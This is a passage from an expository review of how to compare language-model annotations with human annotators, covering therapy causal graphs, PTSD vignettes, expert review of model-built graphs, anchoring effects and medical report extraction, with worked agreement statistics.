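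Llama-3 8B had the conversation as input, so it could have taken the factors in between into account, and it evidently left out many shortcuts. A chain of five factors with every shortcut added has ten triangles, while the model's graphs had about one each. Gupta and colleagues didn't report a test in which the same model drew the whole graph at once, so the pairwise questions are a plausible but unproven cause of the extra links.

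Ong, Arnaout and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks*. They generated networks from 77 therapy sessions with six clients. They also asked about one pair of themes at a time, and drew a link only if a majority of three models agreed on it. The networks still had so many links that Ong and colleagues called them dense and confusing, even if every link was plausible. Voting can remove links that one model adds by accident, but not links that all three add because of the form of the question.

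Average similarity hides this kind of consistent difference. The way two clinicians differ may change from patient to patient. A model that always adds shortcuts can be as similar to each clinician, on average, as they are to each other, but a therapist who uses it every day will see the same bias every time. An evaluator can detect this bias by subtracting triangle counts and keeping the sign. On average, clinician A drew 0.26 more triangles per graph than clinician B, while the model drew 0.66 more than A and 0.92 more than B.

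Other measurements by Gupta and colleagues reveal similar differences in style:

- **Links per factor.** They measured how far one graph's distribution of links per factor must shift to match the other's, using the earth mover's distance. It averaged 0.61 between clinicians and between 1.20 and 1.42 between the model and a clinician. Gupta and colleagues describe these values as being of the same order of magnitude, but the model's distances are about twice as large.
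- **Central factors.** The clinicians routed most causes through one or two factors, while the model spread them more evenly.
- **Kinds of factors.** The clinicians connected presenting problems most strongly with the factors that perpetuate them. The model put relatively more weight on recent triggers.

The last difference could affect treatment, since a therapist can work on a habit that maintains a problem but can't undo the event that started it.

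An evaluator who regards shortcuts as harmless can score which factors lead to which others, directly or through a chain. If two graphs share a three-factor chain and one adds a shortcut from the first factor to the third, their F1 is 0.80 when we count links but 1.0 when we count all direct and indirect effects. Vashishtha and colleagues recommend a related approach that compares only the causal order of the factors. In their simulations with six factors, graphs that fully matched the true order differed from the true graph by up to 14 links.

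Scores of this kind work less well for therapy graphs that contain loops, such as worry causing insomnia and insomnia causing worry. Every factor in a loop leads to every other, so the factors have no single order and the score can't show which arrows someone drew between them. These scores also hide the clutter that Ong and colleagues disliked, so an evaluator should report a score based on direct links as well.

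### Are the extra links plausible?

Gupta and colleagues report that experts generally considered the extra links plausible, and suggest that the model found connections the clinicians had missed. This is possible. A clinician who draws a chain with few links has chosen what to emphasise, and hasn't necessarily denied the other connections.

The ratings are weak evidence for it, though. Raters who didn't know where the graphs came from scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including completeness, link plausibility and clinical usefulness. The methods section describes five raters, but the results section gives scores from three. Link plausibility averaged about 3.4, where 3 means acceptable but in need of some refinement. Each graph got a single plausibility score for all its links, so a rater could doubt every shortcut in a graph and still give it a 3 or a 4.

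The raters also barely agreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was between about −0.02 and 0.07. Kappa can be this low even when raters are only a point apart, because it counts a 3 and a 4 as a full disagreement, and most scores were in the middle of the scale. The three raters' totals were fairly close, at 22.3, 19.3 and 19.7 out of 30, so they didn't differ greatly on the model's overall quality. But one rater's score for a particular graph barely predicted another's, so the ratings can't identify which graphs are good.

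Ong and colleagues asked raters to choose the best of three computer-generated networks for each session. Kappa was 0.61 for which network was clearest, 0.40 for which had the better connections and 0.10 for which gave the most therapeutic insight. Agreement was therefore lowest on therapeutic insight, the criterion that matters most for treatment. Ong and colleagues point out that clinicians often see the same client differently, and argue that the real test is whether using the networks improves treatment. That would be a better test of a clinical tool, but neither study ran it.

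A direct test of the shortcuts would have raters judge individual links without knowing who drew them. The links should include the model's shortcuts, links that clinicians drew, and links from other patients' graphs. If raters accept the shortcuts about as often as the clinicians' links and much more often than the links from other patients, the shortcuts are plausible. If they accept nearly every link, the ratings are little evidence either way.

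### Comparing the similarities session by session

With the graphs that Gupta and colleagues already have, an evaluator could make a sounder comparison in five steps:

1. **Score all three pairs in every session.** The pairs are A with B, the model with A, and the model with B. Each needs the same measure and the same matching rule. Edge similarity may depend on which graph's links we start from, since a graph with many links offers more chances of a good match, so the evaluator should calculate it in both directions and average.
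2. **Take the difference within each session.** If *s* is the similarity score and M, A and B are the three graphs of session *i*, then

   d<sub>i</sub> = [*s*(M<sub>i</sub>, A<sub>i</sub>) + *s*(M<sub>i</sub>, B<sub>i</sub>)] / 2 − *s*(A<sub>i</sub>, B<sub>i</sub>)

A negative difference means that the model's graphs resemble the clinicians' graphs less than the clinicians' graphs resemble each other. Because each group had different clinicians, the evaluator should report the average difference for each group as well as for all the sessions. To bootstrap these averages, the evaluator repeatedly draws 23 sessions at random from each group, allowing repeats, and recalculates the averages each time. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results shows how much each average depends on which sessions happened to be in the study. To find a floor for the similarities,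 the evaluator calculates them between graphs from different sessions.

Taking differences within sessions removes the effect of session difficulty, which may raise or lower all three scores at once. The bootstrap therefore has to keep each session's three scores together. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, apply the same principle to ordinary labels. In each resample, they use the same items to calculate agreement among the human annotators and agreement in groups where a model has replaced one of them.

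Bootstrap units should be independent of each other. Ong and colleagues' 77 sessions came from only six clients, so an evaluator should resample clients instead of sessions, which would make the interval much wider. Deciding whether a remaining difference is small enough for a model to replace a clinician also requires a formal test with a margin fixed in advance.

Ideally, the human annotators and the model would work from the same instructions. Nakamura and colleagues gave both the same codebook and didn't let the human coders discuss difficult cases, since the models wouldn't have had access to those discussions. For the therapy graphs, the annotators and the model would need the same rule about whether to draw a direct link from A to C when the graph already links A to B and B to C.

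Some researchers divide the two similarities instead of subtracting them. Ronchetti, Jud and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection*, did this for an algorithm that measures changes in a layer at the back of the eye, where nobody knows the true change. They used Williams' index, which is the average similarity between the algorithm and the experts divided by the average similarity among the experts. An index above 1 means that the algorithm agrees with the experts at least as well as they agree with each other. For the therapy graphs, the group means give these values:

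| Sessions | NetSimile | Edges | Node set | Node centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Group 2 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Pooled | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Most of these similarity scores look respectable, but a score of 0.92 can be taken to mean that the model is 92 percent as good as a clinician only if unrelated graphs would score 0.

### The different-session floor

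Many patients talk about sleep, worry and family conflict in intake sessions, so graphs of unrelated patients will have similar factors. Node-set similarity blurs these factors further by averaging them. If graphs of two different patients typically scored 0.70, a hypothetical figure, the clinicians' pooled 0.81 would be only 0.11 above that baseline and the model's 0.75 only 0.05 above it. The ratio would then be 0.42 instead of 0.92. Gupta and colleagues don't report the real baseline, and without it we can't conclude from their high embedding scores that the model found largely the same factors as the clinicians.

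Sørbye, Dahl and colleagues (2019), in *Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language*, measured such a floor for written case formulations. For each patient, several clinicians listened to the same recorded interview and independently wrote a formulation. Six raters then scored the similarity of pairs of formulations from 1 to 7, without knowing whether both described the same patient. The average was 4.6 for 30 pairs about the same patient and 1.9 for 30 pairs about different patients.

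The score of 4.6 is hard to interpret by itself, because it means only a little more than half of the content matched. The 2.7-point gap between scores for the same patient and for different patients is clearer evidence that the formulations were specific to the patient. The gap was smaller for the part that explains the patient's problems, which scored 3.9 for the same patient and 1.7 for different patients. The raters were told to disregard biographical details, but they may have recognised some pairs from them, which would have widened the gap.

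The floor matters even more for NetSimile because the score doesn't depend on what the factors are. If two clinicians both draw short chains, their graphs will score high even if one is about grief and the other about gambling. If graphs from different sessions also score about 0.45, the clinicians' pooled score of 0.45 would show only that they draw graphs in a similar style.

Braylan and colleagues found a comparable weakness in a distance that compares only how many named entities two annotators marked in a news text. Sigma, their measure of how much of the agreement is clearly better than chance, was 0.20 with this distance and at least 0.63 with distances that also compared the entities themselves.

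A network's shape can still carry some information about its content. Berlingerio and colleagues found that, among the large networks they studied, those with more similar shapes also had more nodes in common. But those networks, such as co-authorships in successive years, had thousands of nodes. The different-session floor would show whether the same holds for graphs of a dozen factors.

No new annotation is necessary to calculate this floor. In a group of 23 sessions, there are 506 ways to pair a graph by clinician A with a graph by clinician B from another session. The evaluator should calculate a separate floor for the model and each clinician, because comparing the floors helps to separate style from content. Suppose the group 2 results looked like this:

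| Pair | Same session | Different sessions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Model and clinician | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The values for different sessions are again invented. Even when the graphs are about different patients, the clinicians' graphs would resemble each other more than the model's graphs resemble them, which is a difference in style. Either score is 0.08 higher when the two graphs are about the same patient, so the model's graphs would depend on the individual patient about as much as the clinicians' do. If the model's floor were 0.37 instead, its graphs would be almost as similar to a clinician's graph of the wrong patient as to one of the right patient.

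Random graphs provide another benchmark. *Network comparison and the within-ensemble graph distance* (2020) recommends measuring distances between random graphs generated with the same settings, because it is often unclear which features a distance captures. For therapy graphs, an evaluator could keep the number of factors and links in each graph and place the links at random. If the real graphs are no more similar to each other than the random ones are, the score mostly reflects size and density. The different-session floor is still needed, since real graphs of unrelated patients may share clinical conventions that random graphs lack.

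NetSimile was designed to compare graphs without knowing which nodes correspond. *Brain network similarity* treats such methods as one of two families. Therapy graphs have labelled factors, so an evaluator can match the factors first and then compare the links between them. The matching would be imperfect, because one clinician's "stress at work" may cover two of another's factors. But a score based on matched links would at least distinguish a correct link from a wrong one in the same position.

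### What two annotators cannot establish

With two clinicians, each session has only one human–human similarity score, so we can't tell whether that score is typical. In group 1, the NetSimile score between the clinicians is 0.37, lower than the other two pairwise scores of 0.40 and 0.46. One clinician may have drawn unusual graphs, or any two clinicians may differ this much.

The bootstrap estimates how the results would vary with other sessions, but every resample contains the same clinicians. A narrow interval would therefore not show how the model compares with clinicians outside the study.

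With a third clinician, the evaluator could calculate the same index for each clinician as for the model. Suppose three clinicians have pairwise similarities of 0.37 (A and B), 0.45 (A and C) and 0.53 (B and C). The Williams' index for each clinician is their average similarity to the other two, divided by the similarity between those two. It is 0.77 for A, 1.00 for B and 1.32 for C. A model with an index of 0.72, as in group 2, would then be only slightly more unusual than A, who may be competent. With two clinicians, the evaluator can calculate the model's index but has no human index to compare it with.

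More clinicians would also help to interpret the disputed links. If two clinicians leave out a link that the model draws, they may think it is wrong or too obvious to include. If a third clinician draws it, the link is more likely to be a legitimate choice, though it could still be a mistake.

Gupta and colleagues could have learned more from the same four clinicians if all four had annotated some of the same sessions. Each shared session would have yielded six human–human similarities instead of one. The shared sessions would also have shown whether the clinicians in group 2 agreed more because of their patients or because of how they draw graphs.

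## Causal links in vignettes whose intended graph is known

Nobody knew the correct graph for the therapy sessions, so an evaluator could only compare one reader's graph with another's. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) instead generated a causal graph at random, had a language model write a patient's story from it, and asked two people and two models which causal links the story expressed. We can therefore check whether the raters who agreed most with each other also found most of the intended links.

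### From graph to vignette

The graphs follow a standard psychological account of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The account has five components: the memory of the trauma, the triggers that bring it back, negative beliefs about oneself and the world, a sense of current threat, and coping strategies, such as avoidance, that keep the disorder going. Each component can influence the other four, which gives 20 possible directed links. For each invented patient, the software included each component with probability 0.7, and then each link between two included components with probability 0.7. It also gave each link a random weight for its prominence in the story.

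A language model then wrote 500 to 700 words about the patient, using the graph, some demographic details and a few symptoms for each included component. In one vignette, an army engineer who survived an explosion believes that the world is dangerous and therefore avoids anything stressful, which expresses a link from beliefs to strategies. The same model checked its draft for each required link and added a sentence for any it found missing. It was told not to invent links, but it didn't check the draft for extra ones.

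Each patient also had two control vignettes. For one, the model received the demographics and symptoms but no graph, and for the other it received only the demographics. Two clinical raters (H1 and H2) and two DeepSeek models (V4 Flash and V4 Pro) read all three versions for 50 patients, so 50 of the 150 vignettes were written from a graph. They saw only the text and did not know the graph or the version. Each answered 20 yes-or-no questions per vignette, or 3,000 in total.

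### Agreement and recovery

Oren and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the two raters' average share of yes answers. Chance agreement in AC1 is highest when yes and no are equally common, whereas in kappa it rises as one answer becomes rarer. If two raters each say yes to 30 percent of the questions and agree on 80 percent of them, AC1 is 0.66 and kappa is 0.52. AC1 values therefore shouldn't be compared with kappas from other studies.

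They measured how well each rater recovered the graph using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the rater's yes-or-no answers and the links in the graph. A value of 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than chance. On the 50 vignettes with a graph, H1 scored 0.408, Pro 0.379, Flash 0.319 and H2 0.318. On the controls, all four scored close to zero, as expected, because the writer had never seen the graph.

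| Pair | Agreement (AC1), all 150 vignettes | Average recovery of the two raters, 50 vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Flash and Pro | 0.748 | 0.35 |
| H1 and Pro | 0.699 | 0.39 |
| H1 and Flash | 0.680 | 0.36 |
| H2 and Pro | 0.668 | 0.35 |
| H2 and Flash | 0.647 | 0.32 |
| H1 and H2 | 0.631 | 0.36 |

The two people agreed with each other at 0.631 and with the models at 0.647 to 0.699. Oren and colleagues conclude that a model is indistinguishable from an additional human annotator on this task. All the pairs judged the same vignettes, which makes the comparison fairer than many. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a study of car adverts, for example, kappa was 0.682 between a model and people on 1,301 tasks, and 0.641 between people on only the 108 tasks that two people had both done. But Oren and colleagues had only one human pair, as in each therapy session, so 0.631 may not be typical.

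Flash and Pro agreed more than any other pair, at 0.748, but H1 recovered more of the graph than either of them. H1 and H2 agreed least, yet their average recovery was slightly higher than that of the two models.

Agreement between a person and a model did rise with recovery. H1 recovered more than H2 and agreed more with both models, and Pro recovered more than Flash and agreed more with both people. This is what we'd expect if raters of the same kind share habits that raise their agreement without helping them read the text. But with two raters of each kind, both comparisons would come out this way one time in four by chance. The differences in recovery are also small. Each recovery figure comes from 1,000 judgements, so its standard error is about 0.03 even if we treat the judgements as independent. And two-thirds of the judgements behind the agreement figures come from the controls, which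 had no graph to recover.

There is independent evidence that related models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In its largest dataset, with 349 models, the rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company, other things being equal. More accurate models also had more errors in common. The agreement of 0.748 between two DeepSeek models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

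Another part of the vignette study shows that doctors and models can each agree among themselves but differ widely from each other. Two doctors and three models judged whether each component was present in a larger set of vignettes. For the 110 vignettes that models wrote from demographics alone, agreement (AC1) on whether a sense of current threat was present was 0.67 between the doctors and averaged 0.55 between pairs of models, but was only 0.10 across all five raters. The models marked it as present far more often than the doctors did.

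### Intended links and expressed links

The raters agreed with each other much more than the graph can explain. They also scored the prominence of each link from 0 to 1, and in the vignettes with a graph these scores correlated with the specified weights at 0.43 for H1 and 0.36 for H2. If the two sets of scores had only the weights in common, they would correlate with each other at about 0.43 × 0.36, or 0.15. The intraclass correlation between H1 and H2, a measure of agreement for scores on a scale, was 0.67 across all 150 vignettes. Most of their agreement therefore came from something else, such as links in the text that were not in the instructions, or shared expectations about how PTSD works.

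The main limit of the design is that the graph records what the writer was supposed to express, which may differ from what the text expresses. When Flash judged a larger sample of 110 vignettes with a graph, it marked 75 percent of the specified links as present, but also 35 percent of the unspecified ones. In the controls, it marked about 30 percent of the links that were absent from the unused graph. A story about PTSD seems to convey around a third of the possible links whatever the writer's instructions.

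The link from triggers to threat shows the problem. Flash found it in every vignette that was supposed to contain it and, judging by the reported scores, in about three-quarters of the others. Oren and colleagues think the model tends to infer this link whenever a text mentions both components. That may be so, but it is also hard to describe a soldier going rigid when someone shouts without conveying that the shout made him feel in danger. A rater who marks the link in such a vignette has read the text correctly but is marked wrong because the graph omits it. Likewise, a rater who leaves out a specified link is right if the writer failed to express it.

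Even a perfect reader would therefore score below 1, by an unknown amount. The ranking of raters is also uncertain, because a rater who marks only emphatic links may match the graph better than one who notices every implied link. H1's lead over H2 could come from a stricter threshold for marking links as easily as from closer reading.

Recovery could also be too generous. Links exist only between included components, so a rater could ignore causal language and mark every link between two components that the text mentions. This shortcut would score 0.74, well above any of the four raters, under the study's stated probabilities and with a text that mentions exactly the included components. The control with symptoms but no graph suggests that the shortcut is not the main explanation. The writer in that control also received symptoms only for the included components, yet Flash's average recovery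 of links across the study's larger samples fell from 0.41 with the graph to 0.03 without it. Its recovery of components fell much less, from 0.46 to 0.34, so something in the wording about causes must explain the difference.

An evaluator could test whether a text expresses a link its writer intended by deleting or rewriting the sentence meant to convey it and asking new raters about both versions. If the raters' answers don't change, they were inferring the link from the rest of the story or from what they already believed about PTSD.

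### Reviewing a model's graph

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, also found that experts agreed with a model more than with each other, though the experts had a different task. The study examined how AI agents reason while working on scientific problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the record of each run into a graph. The nodes are steps such as hypotheses, tests and pieces of evidence, and the links show, for example, which test addresses which hypothesis. Three experts reviewed 25 of these graphs. They agreed with the model 95.7 percent of the time and with each other 92.6 percent of the time, which Ríos-García and colleagues take as confirmation that the model performs within the range of expert judgement.

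The experts almost certainly saw the model's labels before judging. The paper doesn't describe their screen, but it says that they "reviewed" the sample and that the great majority of their answers were "correct", which only makes sense as a verdict on an existing label. The 95.7 percent is therefore the share of the model's labels that the experts accepted, and the 92.6 percent is how often two experts gave the same verdict on a label.

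With verdicts like these, experts will usually agree with the model more than with each other. If two experts reject shares *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> of the labels, and both reject a share *b*, then

average expert–model agreement = 1 − (*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>)/2

expert–expert agreement = 1 − *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b*

The second figure is higher only if *b* is more than a quarter of *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>. If two experts reject equally often, each must share more than half of their rejections with the other.

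The experts in this study did not come close to that. The first rejected 7.2 percent of the model's nodes and the second 0.7 percent. Their reported agreement of 92.1 percent equals 100 − 7.2 − 0.7, which is what we would expect if they never rejected the same node. They differed even more on links, where the first rejected 12.9 percent and the second 0.2 percent. The model therefore made about 56 mistakes in 433 links according to the first expert and one according to the second.

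Cohen's kappa between the experts was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading when nearly every answer is the same, and prefer a version that fixes chance agreement at 50 percent, which gives 0.853. Kappa is unstable with so few rejections, but a review is meant to find the model's mistakes, and the experts hardly ever flagged the same ones.

A review of this kind also does little to detect what the model left out. The agreement figures cover the nodes and links that the model proposed, and it was told to omit anything uncertain. Such omissions matter because several of the study's main findings are about missing links. A hypothesis counts as untested if no link connects it to a test, and evidence counts as ignored if nothing later uses it. Ríos-García and colleagues report untested hypotheses in 53 percent of traces and ignored evidence in 68 percent. Any link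 that the model overlooked could have raised these percentages, and the experts' acceptance of the other links would not have revealed the omission.

The vignette raters had to decide on all 20 links from the text, including any that a model might have missed, with no proposed answer to accept. Their agreement of 0.631 therefore comes from a much harder test than the 92.6 percent does.

### How a proposed answer changes the judgement

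The arithmetic above assumes that experts judge each proposed label on its merits. But people also tend to accept answers they wouldn't have given themselves. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured this in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, using five students with months of experience drawing dependency trees. For each of 360 sentences, one student corrected a tree another student had drawn, and two others each corrected the output of a different parser. The students didn't know where the trees they corrected came from.

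One of the parsers attached and labelled 82.3 percent of words correctly when the reference started from a person's draft, and 89.2 percent when the reference was a corrected version of the parser's own output. It also gained about two points when the reference was corrected output from the other parser, so part of the advantage extended to any system that tends to produce similar parses.

Better references did not cause the extra agreement. When the references disagreed about which word another word depends on, the fifth student preferred the version that started from a person's draft 61 to 64 percent of the time. This figure was 78 to 79 percent when a reviewer had approved a proposal made by only one parser, and 58 percent when both parsers had made the same proposal. Agreement between the parsers was therefore some evidence that a proposal was correct in this case, where they used different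 training algorithms and features but had learned from the same annotated sentences.

Reviewing a shared draft can also raise agreement between annotators. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which annotators agreed on 92.8 percent of part-of-speech labels when they worked from scratch and on 96.5 percent when they corrected a program's output. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since a good draft prevents slips, but the agreement figure doesn't show how much came from preventing slips and how much from errors that both annotators let through.

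The effect can be larger when the labels call for interpretation. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowd workers label the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination. GPT-4's average F1 against the majority label was 0.47 when the workers had seen no suggestions and 0.79 when they had seen GPT-4's. All five workers agreed with 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and with 38 percent when the interface highlighted those labels. Experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but the experiment didn't test this.

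Reviewers don't always accept automatic annotations as they are. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), annotators worked on semantic frames, which record the kind of situation a sentence describes and who or what plays each role in it. They accepted only 6.6 percent of the automatic annotations unchanged and discarded 19.7 percent. But most of the final annotations were edited versions of the automatic ones, which could still have influenced the result.

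Evaluators can keep the benefits of review by collecting independent answers first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' attributes from what they say, annotators see the model's output only after making their own initial judgement. Comparing the two is still useful then, because the model had found several examples that people had overlooked. For the reasoning traces, the experts could have drawn the links in a few traces from scratch before opening the model's graphs. Their first drawings could be used to measure agreement and find links that the model had missed, and their revised drawings could serve as the reference.

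## Fields extracted from medical reports

Doctors write most of their findings as prose, so anyone who wants to count strokes or tumours across thousands of patients first has to turn each report into a filled-in form. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* tests 15 language models on this task, using about 4,000 reports. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier and are open-weight, so a hospital can run them on its own computers. On average, the best models agreed with human annotators as closely as the annotators agreed with each other, but the results differed greatly between fields.

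The reports covered six medical topics, one of them in both English and Dutch, for a total of seven datasets. The researchers tested each model with six prompting methods, ranging from bare instructions to a sequence of questions in which later ones depended on earlier answers. This gave 90 combinations of model and prompt per dataset.

The researchers scored each type of field differently. For multiple-choice fields, they used balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers within each reference category, averaged over the categories. Numbers had to match exactly. For free text and lists, they compared embeddings. A form's overall score was the unweighted average of its field scores.

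### Who the annotators were

Many of the annotators were students, although the methods section describes them as domain experts. Final-year medical students annotated the brain scan reports, and a neuroradiologist resolved their disagreements. A medical student annotated the melanoma reports, and a doctoral student reviewed some of them. The Czech sarcoma reports had the strongest reference because three clinicians annotated each report and then agreed on one version.

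| Reports | Best model (95% interval) | Between annotators (95% interval) | Reports with a second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, Dutch | 0.85 (0.84–0.86) | 0.88 (0.85–0.91) | 100 of 948 |
| Soft-tissue tumours, English | 0.76 (0.73–0.79) | 0.73 (0.67–0.79) | 50 of 300 |
| Soft-tissue tumours, Dutch | 0.70 (0.66–0.73) | 0.68 (0.62–0.74) | 50 of 327 |
| Melanomas, Dutch | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.76 (0.73–0.79) | 120 of 1,252 |
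| Sarcomas, Czech | 0.76 (0.73–0.79) | 0.78 (0.76–0.81) | 80 of 80 |

The best models also scored 0.89 on reports about bowel cancer that had spread to the liver and 0.95 on reports about other liver tumours, but those datasets have no human–human score.

Only the melanoma intervals don't overlap. Even that comparison is with the agreement between a medical student and a doctoral student, so it doesn't show that the model reads a report as well as a pathologist.

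The two columns of scores also come from different sets of reports, except for the sarcomas. The model's score covers the whole dataset, while the annotators' score covers only the small part that two people read. The researchers could have scored the model on just the doubly annotated reports and resampled those reports to get a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores.

Another problem with the sarcoma comparison is that the model was compared with a consensus of three clinicians, while the clinicians were compared with each other. A consensus usually contains fewer errors than one person's answers, so it is easier to agree with. The gap between the model's 0.76 and the clinicians' 0.78 therefore probably understates the model's shortfall. This matters less for the other datasets, where one person produced the reference for most reports.

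### Single fields

| Field | Best model (95% interval) | Between annotators (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma: cancer found in the sentinel lymph node | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 0.60 (0.46–0.72) |
| Melanoma: report revises an earlier one | 0.30 (0.26–0.33) | 0.59 (0.43–0.77) |
| Brain: number of microbleeds | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 0.81 (0.74–0.88) |
| Brain: number of infarcts in the cerebellum | 0.65 (0.62–0.68) | 0.83 (0.76–0.90) |
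| Sarcoma: invasion of blood vessels | 0.99 (0.97–1.00) | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) |
| Sarcoma: necrosis (dead tissue) | 0.62 (0.52–0.71) | 0.88 (0.83–0.93) |
| Soft tissue, Dutch: reason for the request | 0.48 (0.29–0.72) | 0.47 (0.26–0.63) |

The five datasets with human–human scores have 62 fields in total, so a few gaps of this kind would arise by chance. But the intervals are clearly separated in every row except the last.

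On the sarcoma form, the model's average score is 0.02 below the clinicians', but their scores on a single field typically differ by 0.12. The model does much better than the clinicians on blood vessels and much worse on necrosis, and these differences offset each other in the average. Necrosis is one of the features pathologists use to grade a sarcoma, so for a researcher who needs the grade, good scores on other fields don't make up for errors on necrosis.

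The model's lead in the melanoma average is similarly uneven across fields. The model is ahead on ten of the 15, behind on four and tied on one. The lymph node field alone accounts for 0.02 of the 0.05 lead.

The researchers conclude that the subjectivity of the task often limits performance more than any weakness of the models does. The field for the reason for a pathology request fits this explanation, since the annotators agreed with each other as poorly as the model agreed with them, although the intervals are too wide to conclude much. The necrosis field doesn't fit, because the clinicians agreed well on it. The reports must therefore have been clear enough for people to answer consistently.

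*Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* (2025) combines fields more strictly, counting a report as correct only if every field is correct. A small Llama model, fine-tuned on researchers' labels, averaged 90 percent on this score over four datasets and passed a statistical test of being no worse than a second human annotator. If a model gets each of ten fields right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, only about 60 percent of its reports will be entirely correct. The score doesn't show which fields were wrong, so researchers still need a score for each field.

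### Missing values and wrong values

An empty field can mean that a doctor looked and found nothing, or that the report doesn't mention the condition. The brain scan form distinguishes these cases by using 0 for an infarct that the report rules out and "missing" for one it doesn't mention.

Suppose that of 100 patients' reports, 10 describe an infarct in the cerebellum, 60 rule it out and 30 don't mention it. Among patients with a stated finding, the infarct rate is 10 out of 70, or 14 percent. If a model turns every "missing" into 0, the rate drops to 10 percent.

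The boundary between 0 and "missing" is hard to draw consistently. The researchers' prompt includes a worked example of a report with no infarcts anywhere in the brain. The answer for the whole brain is 0, but the answer for the cerebellum is "missing" because the report doesn't mention the cerebellum. An annotator could just as reasonably have written 0, since the cerebellum is part of the brain.

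A mismatch in how missing information was recorded may also explain the model's worst melanoma result, a score of 0.30 on whether a report revises an earlier one. The reference answers for this field appear to be only "yes" and "no". But the prompt told the model to write "not specified" when a report gave no information, and the single example in the winning combination's prompt did so for a report with no sign of a revision. If the annotators wrote "no" in such cases, a model that followed its instructions would have been wrong nearly every time. With two categories, always answering "no" would score 0.50, so the model's score looks more like the result of mismatched conventions than a failure to understand the reports.

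The field for splinter infarcts (very small strokes) shows a similar pattern. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.67, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.67. With three possible answers, a model gets this score when it is always right on two of them and always wrong on the third.

The conventions also differ between forms. On the liver tumour form, "presence of fibrosis" is either "yes" or blank, so a model doesn't have to tell an excluded finding from an unmentioned one. This makes the form easier and may have contributed to the high score of 0.95.

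Evaluators should therefore count omissions, wrong values and invented values separately. Suppose a form has ten fields, of which the reference fills six and leaves four blank, and three models each make two errors:

| Model's errors | Fields right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves two filled fields blank | 8 of 10 | 4/4 | 4/6 | 0.80 |
| Enters two wrong values | 8 of 10 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 0.67 |
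| Fills two fields that should be blank | 8 of 10 | 6/8 | 6/6 | 0.86 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. F1 differs between the models, but it penalises a wrong value twice, once in precision and once in recall, and penalises an invented finding least. A doctor might well rank the models differently because, unlike an invented tumour, a blank field prompts someone to check the report. Computing the same three counts between annotators would show whether people also disagree mainly about when to leave a field blank.

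### Differences in wording

Two people can record the same fact differently, so an evaluator has to convert answers to a common form before comparing them. The researchers prompted the model to do some of this conversion, such as changing a surgical margin of 1 cm to 10 mm and a severity score of "1–2" to 1.5.

The Czech counts of dividing cells stayed as text and had to match exactly. One entry is "2mit/50HPF", meaning two dividing cells in 50 microscope fields, and "2/50 HPF" would have counted as a disagreement with it. The clinicians scored 0.76 against each other on this field, while the model scored 0.95 against their consensus. Differences in notation could account for some of that gap, but the published results don't separate them from differences in the number.

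Embeddings tolerate differences in wording, but they also give high scores to wrong answers. The researchers published the similarities that their chosen embedding model assigned to pairs of phrases:

| Reference | Answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | Leukemia | 0.93 |
| Renal cell carcinoma | RCC (its abbreviation) | 0.74 |
| Bladder | Head-and-neck | 0.77 |
| No evidence of tumour | Evidence of tumour | 0.96 |

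With this embedding model, an answer that names the wrong body part scores higher than a correct abbreviation, and an answer that gives the opposite diagnosis scores higher than one with a different spelling. The researchers chose the model because it handled medical terms and translation best, and they recommend fixed categories for fields where a "no" could reverse the meaning.

These values make the free-text results hard to interpret. For tumour location in the English reports, the model and the annotators both scored 0.92. If unrelated locations typically score about 0.77, as bladder and head-and-neck do, naming any body part would earn most of that 0.92. Comparing answers from different patients' reports would show how high unrelated answers actually score.

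### When nearly every answer is the same

Many fields on a medical form have one very common answer, because most patients don't have most conditions. Suppose two annotators check 100 brain scan reports for siderosis, iron deposits left by old bleeding:

| | B: present | B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| **A: present** | 2 | 4 |
| **A: absent** | 4 | 90 |

The two annotators agree on whether siderosis is present in 92 of the 100 reports. Each marks it in 6 percent of reports, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.887. Cohen's kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), which is only 0.29. If each had marked siderosis in half the reports and they still disagreed on eight, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.84.

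Kappa is also unstable in this situation. It would have been 0.39 if both annotators had marked siderosis in one more of the 90 reports, and 0.16 if they had both marked it in one fewer.

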